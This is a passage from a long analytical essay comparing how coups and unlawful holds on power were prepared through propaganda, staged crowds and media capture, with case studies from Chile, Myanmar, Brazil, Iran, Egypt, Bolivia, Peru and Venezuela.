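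American policy made things worse. US bilateral aid fell from $35 million in 1969 to $1.5 million in 1971, and short-term commercial credit from American sources fell from around $300 million to around $30 million in 1972. By late 1972 Chile's economy ministry estimated that almost a third of the diesel trucks at the Chuquicamata copper mine were idle for lack of parts or tyres. But the credit squeeze didn't force the central bank to print nearly three times as much money as it had planned, so Edwards seems right that most of the inflation had domestic causes.

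It is less clear that inflation decided who supported Allende. Navia and Osorio (2017), in *‘Make the Economy Scream’*, used polls and local voting data and found that ideology explained support for him better than class or the economy did. His approval in 1973 was 49.7 percent, so inflation and propaganda had not clearly turned the country against him. They had produced a large, organised minority, or perhaps half the country, that would accept a coup. Truck owners went on strike from late July, and the Church Committee reports general agreement that the strikers could not have lasted on union funds. It found no approval of US money for them, but at least one CIA-funded group had passed some of its money on during an earlier strike.

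The campaign's clearest effect was on General Carlos Prats, Schneider's successor, who also held that the army should obey the constitution. Plotters reported to the CIA that they could not act while he was in command. El Mercurio and the Chilean right ran an intense smear campaign against him, and he resigned in late August. US military intelligence noted that his departure "removed the main factor mitigating against a coup". General Augusto Pinochet replaced him. The armed forces took power on 11 September, and Allende killed himself as soldiers entered the palace.

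After Salvador Allende's death, Chile's junta continued to discredit his government by publishing a *White Book* alleging that the left had a secret "Plan Z" to murder the high command. The CIA thought the plan was probably disinformation, although two of its Chilean collaborators had helped to write the book.

The Church Committee found no evidence that the United States was directly involved in the 1973 coup in Chile, but according to the National Security Archive (2025), the Ford administration withheld White House records from the committee, and Henry Kissinger hid the transcripts of his telephone calls. In one of these calls, days after the coup, Kissinger told Nixon "we didn't do it" and then "I mean we helped them". However, the US government had concluded by October 1972 that the Chilean military would attempt a coup at some point and did not need American help to succeed.

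### Myanmar, 2020–21

Myanmar's army, the Tatmadaw, needed outside money much less. It had its own television channel, its own party, the Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP), and a constitutional right to a quarter of the seats in parliament. In the November 2020 election, voters still gave Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy 920 of the 1,117 seats they could fill, and the USDP 71. According to International IDEA (2024), an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, many people understood the result as a vote against military rule.

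The USDP refused to accept the election result. The party said it had filed 1,164 complaints with the election commission and 127 with the police. At first an army spokesman distanced the army from the party, and the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, said he would accept the outcome. The army then reviewed the voter lists in townships where soldiers and their families had voted. It announced that it had found 5.85 million suspicious entries, and later said it had found many more. On 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers arrested Suu Kyi, the president and the head of the election commission. Min Aung Hlaing said on the army's channel that there had been "terrible fraud in the voter lists".

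Observers disagreed. The Carter Center (2020), an American election-monitoring group, found that voters had been able to express their will freely, and its observers rated 94 percent of the polling stations they visited positively, as Frontier Myanmar reported. The largest domestic group, which had 1,885 observers, saw no major discrepancies in the count. *The 2020 Myanmar General Elections* (Antiquerra, Buenaobra and colleagues, 2021), a report by the regional observer network ANFREL, found counting slow and sometimes disorganised "but overall highly reliable" at the 22 places where the network watched it. The report concluded that the results largely reflected what people wanted.

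These observers were few, and ANFREL's visited 225 polling stations in an election where 27.5 million people voted. They mostly watched queues, ballots and counting, whereas the army's complaint was about the voter lists. Election law did not let ANFREL see the lists, so Antiquerra and colleagues say they could not verify the claim either way. The commission also published results only by constituency, not by polling station, so outsiders had no detailed figures to compare with the lists, which made the army's accusation harder to disprove.

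But a name that appears twice on a voter list matters only if somebody casts the second ballot, and officials inked voters' fingers to prevent that. Teachers who had staffed polling stations published their own reply to the army's charges in *2020 General Election* (2021), which addresses duplicate names, advance ballots and absentees, and calls the charges "empty indictments".

The election had real faults. The commission cancelled voting in many conflict areas, using opaque and inconsistent criteria, which prevented over 1.5 million people from voting. About 600,000 Rohingya had no political rights. Many people thought the commission favoured the ruling party. None of this was the army's main complaint, and the army had long supported excluding the Rohingya. But these faults meant that the election's defenders could not call it entirely fair.

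The fraud claim mattered most as a legal pretext. Article 417 of the constitution, which the army had drafted, allows a one-year state of emergency if the union faces disintegration or a forcible seizure of sovereignty. The army argued that the fraud amounted to such a threat. The president has to declare the emergency, but he was under arrest, so a vice-president nominated by the army's legislators took his place and signed. Antiquerra and colleagues say that the army did not follow the article's procedures. Afterwards the junta appointed a new election commission, which annulled the results. The junta also made election officials sign affidavits that fraud had taken place. The Irish Examiner's *Election watchdog says no credible proof of Myanmar election fraud* describes township figures that state media published as proof.

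The Myanmar army's attempt to discredit the election failed almost completely to persuade the public. The country's largest protests since 1988 followed. Security forces had killed at least 780 civilians by 10 May 2021, but the army held on to power in the cities.

### Brazil, 2021–23

Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain who became president of Brazil in 2019, attacked the electoral system that had elected him. He said that fraud had denied him an outright win in the first round. Brazilians vote on electronic machines that leave no individual paper record for the voter to check. Some computer scientists had criticised this in good faith for years, without believing that anyone had stolen an election. Bolsonaro turned their criticism into an accusation of fraud. In July 2021 he held a long live broadcast to present the proof he had promised, but conceded during it that he had only indications.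 On the morning of 10 August 2021, a column of navy armoured vehicles drove past Congress. Later that day the lower house voted on a constitutional amendment to add printed ballots, which got 229 of the 308 votes it needed.

In July 2022 Bolsonaro repeated the claims to several dozen foreign ambassadors, and the electoral court later barred him from office until 2030 for this. The court had invited the armed forces to help check the system, presumably to win them over, and this gave the defence ministry a platform for its doubts. After Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat Bolsonaro by 50.9 to 49.1 percent in October, the ministry reported that it had found no fraud, then said the next day that it had not ruled fraud out.

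The claims in Brazil were easier to check than those in Myanmar. When the polls close, each voting machine prints its totals and officials post a copy at the polling station, so anyone can compare the sheets with the national count. The federal audit court compared a sample and found no discrepancies. Bolsonaro's party asked the electoral court to throw out the run-off votes from more than half of the machines, arguing that older models had a faulty log. It did not ask to annul votes cast on the same machines in the first round, when it won 99 seats and became the largest party in the lower house. The court rejected the request and fined the party almost 23 million reais.

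Many of Bolsonaro's supporters believed him anyway. They camped outside army bases for two months and asked for military intervention. In an AtlasIntel poll in January 2023, roughly four in ten Brazilians said that Lula had not really won, and more than a third favoured military intervention to annul the result.

A federal police report of November 2024 says that Bolsonaro and his aides privately worked on a draft decree to overturn the election, and that a general on the presidential staff printed a plan to kill Lula, the vice-president-elect and the Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes. Overturning the election before Lula took office on 1 January 2023 would have been a self-coup. Bolsonaro discussed the decree's contents with the heads of the armed forces. The air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, said that the navy commander, Almir Garnier, offered his troops, which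 Garnier denied. Baptista Junior and the army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, refused to help. Baptista Junior testified that Freire Gomes had warned Bolsonaro he might have to arrest him, though Freire Gomes remembered a milder warning about legal consequences.

On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters broke into Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Prosecutors said the rioters hoped the chaos would force the army to step in. Lula put a civilian official in charge of the police rather than call out the army under a law-and-order decree, which would have given generals control of the capital's security. The police cleared the buildings the same day. Troops kept the police out of the protesters' camp that night, and Lula dismissed the new army commander two weeks later.

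On 11 September 2025 a Supreme Court panel voted four to one to convict Bolsonaro of attempting a coup and four related crimes, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. It also convicted seven allies, including Garnier. Bolsonaro denied plotting a coup and said he had only discussed measures the constitution allows, such as a state of siege, and had dropped the idea. His lawyers pointed out that he had never signed a decree, that he was in Florida on 8 January, and that the main witness, his former aide Mauro Cid, had changed his story several times. They also objected that Moraes was both a judge in the case and an alleged target of the plot. The dissenting judge, Luiz Fux, thought the court had no jurisdiction and the evidence did not prove Bolsonaro's guilt. Donald Trump called the case a witch hunt and put heavy tariffs on Brazilian goods.

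Bolsonaro began serving the sentence in November 2025. By the end of that year the panel had convicted 29 people over the plot and acquitted two, one of them a general whom prosecutors had accused of agreeing to provide troops. Congress voted in December to shorten the sentences. Lula vetoed the bill on 8 January 2026, returning it to Congress, which can override a veto.

### Why the same preparation ended differently

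| | Chile | Myanmar | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main charge | Ruining the economy, threatening freedoms | Fraud in the voter lists | Rigged voting machines |
| Who pressed it | Opposition parties and press, partly with CIA money | The army and its party | The sitting president |
| What checks showed | Inflation was real, and the press was still free | Counting was reliable, but outsiders could not see the lists | Audits found no fraud |
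| Public response | Allende's coalition won 43.4 percent in 1973 | Mass protests against the coup | About four in ten doubted the result |
| Top commanders | The commander who opposed a coup resigned | The commander-in-chief led it | Army and air force chiefs refused |

Whether a campaign persuaded the public did not predict whether the seizure of power succeeded. Brazil's campaign convinced tens of millions of people, but the attempt failed. Myanmar's seems to have convinced few people outside the army's own circles, yet the army took power in a morning. Only the last row of the table matches the outcomes. This fits Singh's view that popular opinion hardly matters to whether a coup succeeds.

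An army's willingness to act can't be inferred just from the fact that it acted, but in two of the cases there is evidence from before the outcome. Eleven months before Chile's coup, American officials judged that the country's officers intended one, and Brazil's commanders refused to join a coup weeks before the attack on the capital. In 1970, Chile's army would not move even though the CIA had money, press contacts and an order from the US president. By 1973 the economy had worsened, the opposition parties had lost patience and the army had a new commander. Propaganda played some part in the last two changes, but three years of inflation and strikes are enough to explain much of what changed.

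In Myanmar, the army probably produced its figures partly because it already wanted to overthrow the government. It cited them to justify the coup, but belief in them was not its motive. It had lost two elections in a row, and Min Aung Hlaing was months from the mandatory retirement age. Antiquerra and colleagues add that Donald Trump's refusal to concede the US election that same month probably emboldened the USDP.

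Three cases are too few to separate these causes, and the armies differed in more than their commanders. They also had opposite signals from the United States. Chilean officers knew that Washington had tried to start a coup in 1970 and had good reason to expect its approval. In 2022 American officials repeatedly told Brazil's generals and politicians that the United States would oppose any attempt to overturn the election. Several of Bolsonaro's most important allies, including the speaker of the lower house, had just won their own seats on the same voting machines, and they recognised Lula's win on election night.

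If preparation made a difference anywhere, it probably did so by changing who was in command. Bolsonaro's allies seem to have understood this. Police recovered messages in which Walter Braga Netto, a retired general and Bolsonaro's running mate, told a contact to attack Baptista Junior as a traitor and to praise Garnier. Prats had faced the same treatment in 1973, and most of his fellow generals refused when he asked them to declare their support. In Brazil, the commanders who refused to support a coup kept their posts long enough for it to fail. In a message in the police file, one colonel counted five members of the army's high command against a coup, three strongly in favour, and the rest in their "comfort zone". A campaign like this has to win over the undecided generals, and they did not take a side while the army's commander openly opposed a coup.

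## Staging popular demand for a takeover

Commanders who want a coup can point to crowds outside their bases and describe the takeover as obedience to the people. Brazil's commanders did not want a coup, so they could ignore the crowds camped outside theirs.

If the crowd is missing or too small, organisers can fake it in several ways:

- They can pay people to come. Outsiders usually find out through the money or through someone who handled it.
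- They can inflate the count of people who came for their own reasons. Here the anger is real and only the number is false, so anyone with a map and a photograph can check it.
- They can invent supporters, by copying names onto a petition or opening social media accounts with nobody behind them, which generative AI has made much cheaper. Checking this takes identity records, and usually only the organisers or the platform hold them.

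Much staging doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. If the police hand out flags and stand aside while protesters burn a party office, the protesters are real and nobody hired them, but the state has still decided how large and bold the protest will be.

### Why officers say the people asked them

Officers who stage coups rarely state the usual motives in public. *Coups, Justification, and Democracy* (Yukawa, Kushima and Hidaka, 2019) covers what the perpetrators of 106 successful coups between 1975 and 2014 said in broadcasts, press conferences and interviews. The perpetrators offered a justification for 99 of the coups and almost never mentioned the army's own grievances. In Sierra Leone in 1997, soldiers who resented the president's favours to a paramilitary group justified their coup by talking about democracy and corruption.

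The reasons coup leaders give also change over time. Sani Abacha helped carry out two coups in Nigeria, both the result of power struggles among senior officers. In 1985 he blamed economic mismanagement. In 1993, when the Cold War was over and foreign governments were more hostile to coups, he promised "a lasting and true democracy". Yukawa and colleagues found that the share of coup leaders who cited democracy then fell from 75 percent to 44 percent in 2010–14, and attributed this to weaker foreign criticism. But each of the last two five-year periods had fewer than ten coups, so a couple of cases could account for the fall.

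*Coups and framing* (Yukawa, Hidaka and Kushima, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of framing that have spread since the Cold War. In label framing, the military denies that there was a coup or that the new government is a military one. In value framing, it claims to have acted for democracy. Mohamed ElBaradei, a liberal who became Egypt's vice-president after the 2013 coup, gave an example of label framing when he told CNN that the army had carried out a "recall", according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2013).

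Both claims are easier to make with protesters in the street. *Coup d'état and a democratic signal* (Yukawa, Hidaka and colleagues, 2022) found that since the Cold War, nonviolent protests have made coup attempts more likely and violent protests have not. The researchers think this is because foreign governments approve of peaceful protest and take it as a sign that the new rulers will be moderate. A failing government can provoke both protests and a coup, so some of the link may not be causal, but that would not explain why the link holds only for peaceful protests. If the researchers' explanation is right, plotters have reason to want a large, peaceful crowd.

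### Iran, 1953

Crowds helped to bring down Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister, in August 1953. Mossadegh had nationalised the British-owned oil industry, and the CIA and British intelligence wanted to replace him with General Fazlollah Zahedi. Their first attempt, on the night of 15 August, failed, and the Shah fled the country. On 19 August crowds marched through Tehran, soldiers joined them, and by evening they had ransacked Mossadegh's house.

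*The Shah Is Victorious*, Donald Wilber's chapter on that day in the CIA's secret history of the coup, makes a more limited claim than the common one that these crowds were hired. Wilber had helped to plan the coup. That morning several newspapers printed the Shah's decree appointing Zahedi, and some added an interview with Zahedi that a CIA agent had made up. Royalists were gathering in the bazaar before nine o'clock, and Wilber thought that they "needed only leadership". CIA agents hurried over to provide it. One led a group towards parliament and got it to burn a pro-government newspaper's offices on the way, while another led an attack on three communist papers. Larger groups then came up from the south of the city with sticks and stones. Wilber insists that they included people of all classes and were not the "hoodlums" of earlier weeks.

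The evidence of payment is mostly second-hand. Gasiorowski (2000), in *The CIA Looks Back at the 1953 Coup in Iran*, notes that the agency gave its Tehran station $1 million in April to spend in any way that would bring Mossadegh down, but that Wilber never explains how the demonstrations of 19 August began. Gasiorowski cites an eyewitness, Kennett Love, who believed that American money for the crowds had pushed the dollar from 128 rials to under 80. Traders may also have been selling dollars because they expected American aid. In 1987 Gasiorowski reported, from interviews with retired CIA officers, that agents spent $50,000 on a crowd that posed as communists on 17 August and that real communists then joined it. If so, CIA money helped create the fear that brought other people out two days later. The agency has destroyed almost all its files on the coup, so nobody is likely to establish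 how much it spent. But an internal CIA study from the 1970s acknowledged a role in stirring up demonstrations, according to Malcolm Byrne of the National Security Archive, quoted in Common Dreams (2013).

Some writers credit the coup mostly to Iranians. Darioush Bayandor, a former diplomat under the Shah, argues in *Iran and the CIA* (2010) that senior clerics who feared communism did more than the agency to fill the streets. Reuel Marc Gerecht, a former CIA officer, has claimed that two ayatollahs, Kashani and Behbahani, brought about the coup without American help. Mossadegh had lost allies. He had just dissolved parliament after a referendum with separate polling places for yes and no votes, although he did so partly because the CIA had bribed some deputies. Wilber's own chapter gives these writers some support, since he records that CIA headquarters at first took the news from Tehran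 for a bad joke.

The United States also influenced Iran's domestic opposition, and the historian Ervand Abrahamian shows that it was deeply involved in the country's parliamentary politics long before the 1953 coup. Most likely, many of the marchers were sincere, some were paid, and CIA agents had the most influence over which buildings the early groups attacked.

### Egypt, 2013

Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood became Egypt's first democratically elected president in June 2012, and within a year a great many Egyptians wanted him out of office. He had given himself sweeping powers in November 2012. Egyptian human rights monitors found that the police were torturing and killing at nearly the same rate as under the dictator Hosni Mubarak, according to MERIP's *Rays of Hope in Egypt* (2013).

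In April 2013 a few activists started Tamarod ("rebellion"), a petition for early presidential elections. They claimed two million signatures in ten days and 22 million by the end of June, which means collecting 200,000 a day at first and almost twice that for the next seven weeks. A campaign with a national network might have managed this, but more than four in ten registered voters would have had to sign. The forms asked for national identity numbers, so an independent body could have checked a sample against the electoral roll, but none did. Dissidents within Tamarod put the true total at 8.5 million, and Morsi's supporters claimed 11 million signatures for a petition of their own. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tamarod* (2013) concludes that nobody can verify the 22 million but that the movement clearly built a large grassroots network.

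On 30 June the protesters came out in huge numbers. Estimates of 14, 17, 30 and 33 million circulated around the world. The BBC's *Counting crowds* (2013) could trace the 14 million only to an unnamed military source and the 17 million only to unnamed "experts". The interior ministry denied having given any estimate. Ketchley's *How Egypt's generals used street protests to stage a coup* adds that a former general, Sameh Seif el-Yazal, gave the figure of 33 million on CNN on the night of the coup. El-Yazal later headed an electoral list that backed the coup's leader, General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi.

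Claims about crowd size are usually checked by multiplying the crowd's area by its density. The blog Al-Darb (2013) gives Tahrir Square, the centre of the Cairo protests, an area of 53,000 square metres, plus 13,000 for the approach across the Nile bridge. At four people per square metre, which is already a tight crowd, the whole space holds about 264,000. A million people would have needed to stand about fifteen to the square metre. At four per square metre, 33 million people would have filled the space 125 times. Clark McPhail, a sociologist who studies crowds, estimated that about 200,000 people joined the largest protest in and around Tahrir, and a similar number gathered at the presidential palace.

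Multiplying a crowd's area by its density works badly for marches, because people come and go. Paul Yip of the University of Hong Kong counts marchers at two points on the route and asks those at the second whether they also passed the first. For Hong Kong's annual march in 2013, he estimated roughly 100,000 marchers, while the police announced 66,000 and the organisers 420,000.

Nobody did this across Egypt. Ketchley, a political scientist, instead found news reports of more than 140 anti-Morsi protests on 30 June and added up the reported crowd sizes, which came to a little over one million. This is probably somewhat low, since newspapers miss small protests, and the BBC's correspondent in Cairo thought that millions had taken part nationwide. But even one million is an enormous protest, and it reflected anger that the army had not created. It is about the same share of the population as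 joined the 2017 women's marches in the United States, probably the largest single day of protest in American history.

They did have its help, and that of the police. The evidence varies in quality:

- Interior Ministry sources told Reuters, whose investigation appears in Egypt Independent's *The real force behind Egypt's 'revolution of the state'*, that ministry officials and police helped to collect Tamarod's signatures, signed the petition themselves and joined the protests. The sources were anonymous, but they were boasting more than confessing. "Of course we joined and helped the movement," one said.
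- Moheb Doss, a co-founder of Tamarod, said in BuzzFeed's *How Egypt's Rebel Movement Helped Pave The Way For A Sisi Presidency* (2014) that other leaders of the group took orders from the army. On the night of the coup he watched state television read out, in Tamarod's name, a call for military protection that he did not recognise. Doss had fallen out with the others and had reasons to shift the blame, though several former colleagues backed parts of his story. The three founders he accused declined to comment.
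- Wealthy Egyptians paid for some of the campaign. The billionaire Naguib Sawiris told the New York Times that he had lent it his party's offices, and that Tamarod had not known he was behind the help.
- American officials concluded that the United Arab Emirates had secretly funded protests against Morsi, according to a news article preserved by News Sniffer.
- In a leaked recording, Sisi's office manager appears to ask for 200,000 Egyptian pounds, about $30,000, from a Tamarod account that the Emirates had paid into. Ketchley treats this as evidence that the generals and the Emirates financed the campaign against Morsi. But Middle East Eye's *Leaks from Sisi's office allege far-reaching UAE 'interference' in Egypt* dates the call to January 2014, six months after the coup, and The Arabist warned about the same problem. A pro-Morsi channel broadcast the recording, and a military analyst interviewed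 by Bahgat, in *New leaks allege UAE involvement in Egyptian military fund*, said that the army had called the leaks fabricated.

The security forces also helped by not intervening. Ketchley counted more than 40 attacks on Brotherhood offices between 18 June and 3 July, and the attacks increased sharply after police officers said publicly that they would not protect the buildings. Ketchley's *Egypt in a Time of Revolution* describes how uniformed police led a march to Tahrir on 30 June that called on the army to remove Morsi.

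Ketchley also found that protests were larger in provinces that had voted more heavily for Morsi's opponents in the first round of the 2012 election. This is modest evidence that most of the protesters had never supported Morsi, and that the Brotherhood's own voters had not risen up against it.

### Bolivia, 2019

Whether the fall of Evo Morales was a coup is still disputed. He stood for a fourth term in October 2019 although voters had refused in a 2016 referendum to lift the term limit. Officials stopped publishing the preliminary count for almost a day, and when it resumed his lead was just large enough to avoid a run-off. Three weeks of protests followed, and police units mutinied. On 10 November auditors from the Organization of American States (OAS) reported serious manipulation, Morales offered a new election, and the army commander, Williams Kaliman, "suggested" that he resign. Morales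 resigned that day. Two days later Jeanine Áñez, a senator from a small opposition party, became interim president in a session without a quorum.

Those who deny that Morales's fall was a coup point out that the protests were real, that his own trade union allies also raised the idea of resignation, that the law lets commanders suggest solutions to a crisis, and that the constitutional court accepted Áñez. Those who call it a coup reply that a president whose police have mutinied can't treat such advice as optional. They add that the officials next in line resigned too, one of them after attackers burned his house and seized his brother. The evidence of fraud is also mixed. Nicolás Idrobo, Dorothy Kronick and Francisco Rodríguez later showed that the late shift towards Morales, which the OAS had found suspicious, could be explained without fraud. But they did not test the auditors' other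 findings, such as forged signatures on tally sheets.

The protests do not rule out a coup, because coups often have civilian allies. War on the Rocks lists protests before or during coups in Syria, Iraq and Turkey, and the Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn't a Bug — It's a Feature* makes the same point about the recent coups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Guinea. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, Kaliman's statement was a coup if it was an illegal move to take power, but not if it was only pressure, like the Thai general's blunt advice in 2008. It seems closer to a coup than the Thai case because the president left within hours, but reasonable people can disagree.

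Julián Macías Tovar, who ran social media for the Spanish left-wing party Podemos, reported that tens of thousands of new Twitter accounts had appeared around the time Morales resigned. Many followed Áñez and the protest leader Luis Fernando Camacho, or repeated that there had been no coup in Bolivia, an example of label framing. Macías Tovar sympathised with Morales, and a new account with few followers isn't necessarily fake. Few Bolivians used Twitter before the crisis, and some presumably joined to argue with foreigners. Nobody has publicly established who ran the accounts or how many belonged to real Bolivians.

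Facebook had better evidence about a different network, which it traced to CLS Strategies, a public relations firm in Washington. In August 2020 it removed the network's 55 accounts, 42 pages and 36 Instagram accounts. The people behind the network used fake accounts to pose as locals in the countries they targeted, and praised both Áñez's government and Venezuela's opposition. They spent about $3.6 million on advertising across Venezuela, Mexico and Bolivia. CLS had registered as a lobbyist for Áñez's government in December 2019. The firm defended its record of promoting free elections and opposing oppressive governments. It started working for Áñez after she took office, so it helped her government keep support and played no known part in removing Morales.

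### Whom the displays convinced

In Iran the crowd seems to have changed soldiers' minds. Some had decided beforehand, and the first tank outside parliament came from a battalion that had joined the original plot. But the troops waiting in Sepah Square were undecided, and they fired hundreds of shots over the marchers' heads and then let them pass. By half past ten the chief of staff was telling Mossadegh that he no longer controlled the army. The plotters had failed four days earlier without a crowd. Capozza would say that a mob does not matter in a coup, and this one took the radio station and Mossadegh's house only after tanks and lorries full of soldiers joined it at noon. But the crowd had shown those soldiers that the other side would not shoot at it.

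It also convinced Americans who knew nothing of the CIA's role. Time (1953) called the event "no military coup, but a spontaneous popular uprising" and reported that no army unit had taken part.

Egypt's generals had moved closer to a decision before anyone marched. Sisi later said he had told Morsi in February that Morsi's project was finished, and police and army officers had spent months discussing the Brotherhood over dinner. But one colonel told Reuters that the army had hesitated to defy an elected leader. The protests removed that obstacle, and the inflated numbers probably did so better than the true ones would have. One million protesters were far fewer than the 13.2 million people who had voted for Morsi, but claims of 22 million signatures and 30 million marchers made his opponents appear, at least on television, to outnumber his voters.

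Many people accepted the argument. Cook (2013), in *A Faustian Pact*, writes that millions of Egyptians welcomed the coup. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, said that August that "millions and millions of people" had asked the army to intervene. The US never formally decided whether there had been a coup. Finding that there had been one would have obliged it to cut off most of its $1.3 billion a year in military aid. It had strategic reasons to avoid the word, so it may have cited the crowds mainly as an excuse. The African Union did not accept the argument and suspended Egypt. In late July Sisi called Egyptians back into the streets to support a campaign against violence, and three weeks later the police killed hundreds of Morsi's supporters while clearing a protest camp in Cairo.

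The Bolivian army held back through three weeks of genuine protest, then moved after the police mutiny and the OAS report. Most of the online activity came too late to influence that decision and was aimed largely at foreigners, who mostly divided along existing lines. The Trump administration praised the army, while Mexico gave Morales asylum. Nobody has measured whether the accounts changed any opinions. Morales's party won 55 percent of the vote in October 2020, after almost a year of Áñez's government.

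## Controlling the broadcasters to hold power

Most Egyptians, and nearly everyone abroad, saw the crowds of June 2013 on a screen. Crowds, petitions and officers' statements help a seizure of power mainly if broadcasters carry them. Plotters may need the broadcasters for only a night, but a ruler who wants to stay in office unlawfully needs them for years. Such a ruler also has more ways to influence them, through bribes, advertising, licences, tax debts and the courts. The best evidence of what this costs is the set of receipts kept by the man who paid the bribes in Peru.

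### Peru, 1992–2000

On 5 April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress and suspended the constitution. Soldiers occupied newsrooms in Lima for the first days, but he hardly needed them to win public support. The polling firm Apoyo found that his approval rose from 53 percent in March to 81 percent in April. Peruvians had lived through hyperinflation and a war with the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, and Fujimori had spent months blaming Congress and the courts for the country's problems. Some respondents may have been afraid to criticise him, but most of this support seems to have been real, since he won re-election easily in 1995.

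Alberto Fujimori wanted a third term as president of Peru in 2000, although the constitution allowed only two. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service for him, bribed the people who could have stopped it. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) works out the prices from Montesinos's receipts, written contracts and videotapes. Montesinos filmed himself handing over cash so that he had proof the recipients were guilty too. The tapes also protected him from Fujimori, who could not safely dismiss him while he held them.

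| | Recorded payments | Estimated monthly total | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | Mostly $5,000 to $10,000 a month | About $250,000, partly a guess | Three of the five judges on the Supreme Court |
| Members of Congress | Mostly $5,000 to $20,000 a month | Under $300,000 | Ten for a majority; he bought 17 |
| Television channels | $1.5 million a month for Channel 4, about $500,000 each for Channels 2 and 5 | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

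A typical television owner received about a hundred times as much in bribes as a typical politician, and politicians received somewhat more than judges. Channel 4 alone received five times as much as all the opposition politicians together. These figures exclude favours such as refinanced debts and help with lawsuits, as well as government advertising, which grew by 52 percent between 1997 and 1999 and made the state Peru's biggest advertiser.

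In return for $500,000 a month, Channel 2 signed a contract that let Montesinos review each day's news before broadcast. It also agreed to show nothing about candidates for president or Congress without his written approval. Montesinos met the owners at 12:30 every day to plan the evening news, and his staff transcribed the broadcasts around the clock so that he could check the coverage he had paid for. One tabloid, El Tío, received $3,000 to $4,000 for each front-page headline and $5,000 for each full-page article. Tabloids also ran hundreds of stories insulting journalists who investigated the government.

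Channel 2 had been harder to capture than the others. Its majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, a naturalised Peruvian born in Israel, said he had turned down $19 million to give the government a veto over the news. In 1997 the channel reported that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press, and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The government stripped Ivcher of his citizenship. Only citizens could own a television channel, so a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders friendly to Montesinos. Demonstrations followed in Lima, and the US House of Representatives passed a resolution condemning Peru.

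McMillan and Zoido infer from the prices that television was the strongest check on the government. They argue that citizens are the last constraint on a ruler but face a coordination problem. Television eases it by making a scandal common knowledge, whereas a judge who discovers the same scandal can only rule on it. McMillan and Zoido add that the checks support one another. Controlling the judges is worth nothing to a ruler if the media are free, while controlling the media is worth something by itself and more if the ruler also controls the judges.

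Prices are a weak guide to importance, as McMillan and Zoido partly acknowledge. An owner who was already rich would have cared little about $10,000 a month. But several channels were deep in debt, which lowered their owners' prices.

The larger problem is that the payments also reflected bargaining power. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in 2000 and needed ten more. Montesinos had 69 opposition members to choose from, so if one asked for too much, he could go to the next. But a single unbribed channel with a large audience could ruin him, so every owner could hold out for a high price. Even if a majority in Congress and a silent television industry had each been worth $5 million a month to Montesinos, he would still have paid the politicians a few thousand dollars each and the owners far more. The payments show that he thought control of television was worth at least $3 million a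 month, but they do not show that Congress was worth only $300,000 to him.

The formula may also understate the importance of the courts, because Montesinos needed a judge in order to take Channel 2 from Ivcher. He had less need to bribe judges, since by 1997 the government could dismiss 73 percent of them at will.

Montesinos's mistake in leaving the cable station Channel N alone is better evidence of television's importance than the prices he paid other channels. Channel N had only tens of thousands of viewers, and he had also left alone its owner, the newspaper El Comercio. "What do I care about El Comercio?" he said on one tape, pointing out that it printed only 80,000 copies. On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played a stolen tape at a press conference. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 a month to join Fujimori's side.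 Montesinos ordered the television owners to play it down, but Channel N showed it over and over. The channels he had paid then broadcast it too, perhaps because too many people had already heard about it, and Kouri said on television that the money was a loan.

Two days later Fujimori announced new elections in which he would not stand, and in November he resigned by fax from Japan. The tape was only one cause. Many Peruvians and foreign governments already thought that the May election had been rigged, and there had been large protests in July. Peruvians had also long suspected bribery, so the broadcast mainly gave them proof and the knowledge that everyone else had seen it.

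### Venezuela, April 2002

Peru's ruler captured private television, but in Venezuela its owners sided with those trying to remove the president. Hugo Chávez, who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency in 1998. By 2002 he had one national channel, the state-owned VTV, while the four main private channels, RCTV, Venevisión, Televen and Globovisión, gave uniformly hostile coverage, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Media*. Chávez partly compensated by ordering all stations to carry his speeches live, which he did 1,710 times in nine years, for a total of 1,048 hours.

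On 11 April 2002 the private channels gave extensive coverage to an opposition march on the presidential palace, where gunfire killed both marchers and supporters of Chávez. Each side blamed the other. That afternoon the government forced all the private channels off the air, the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2002) reported the next day. Human Rights Watch does not mention this shutdown, and describes only the coup supporters' closures as interruptions. Police who had joined the coup then occupied the state channel VTV, which according to CPJ was off the air from the evening of 11 April to 13 April.

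Overnight the military high command announced that Chávez had resigned. He was in military custody, and he later denied resigning. The claim spread widely, and even CPJ repeated it as fact in its statement of 12 April. Pedro Carmona, the head of the main business federation, declared himself president and dissolved the National Assembly and the Supreme Court. When the attorney general said at a live press conference that Chávez had not resigned, the channels cut him off.

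As Chávez's supporters filled the streets on 13 April, the private channels showed old films and cartoons. Andrés Izarra, a news producer at RCTV who resigned over this, described the decision in *Venezuela's Media Coup*, an opinion piece by Naomi Klein in The Nation. He said that RCTV learned from an American affiliate on the day of the coup that soldiers had jailed Chávez, and that it had a reporter at the palace when Chávez's supporters retook it, but broadcast neither story. Izarra is not a neutral witness, because he later became Chávez's communications minister, but the films and cartoons are not in dispute.

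The owners said they were protecting their staff, who were in real danger. CPJ reports that demonstrators surrounded three of the channels at about 7 p.m. on 13 April and broke windows at RCTV, which evacuated most of its staff that night. But this danger cannot explain why the channels had ignored news of Chávez's detention the day before. Many reporters disliked their employers' choices as much as they feared the crowds. "We journalists are in the middle, completely defenseless," one told CPJ for *Cannon Fodder* (2002).

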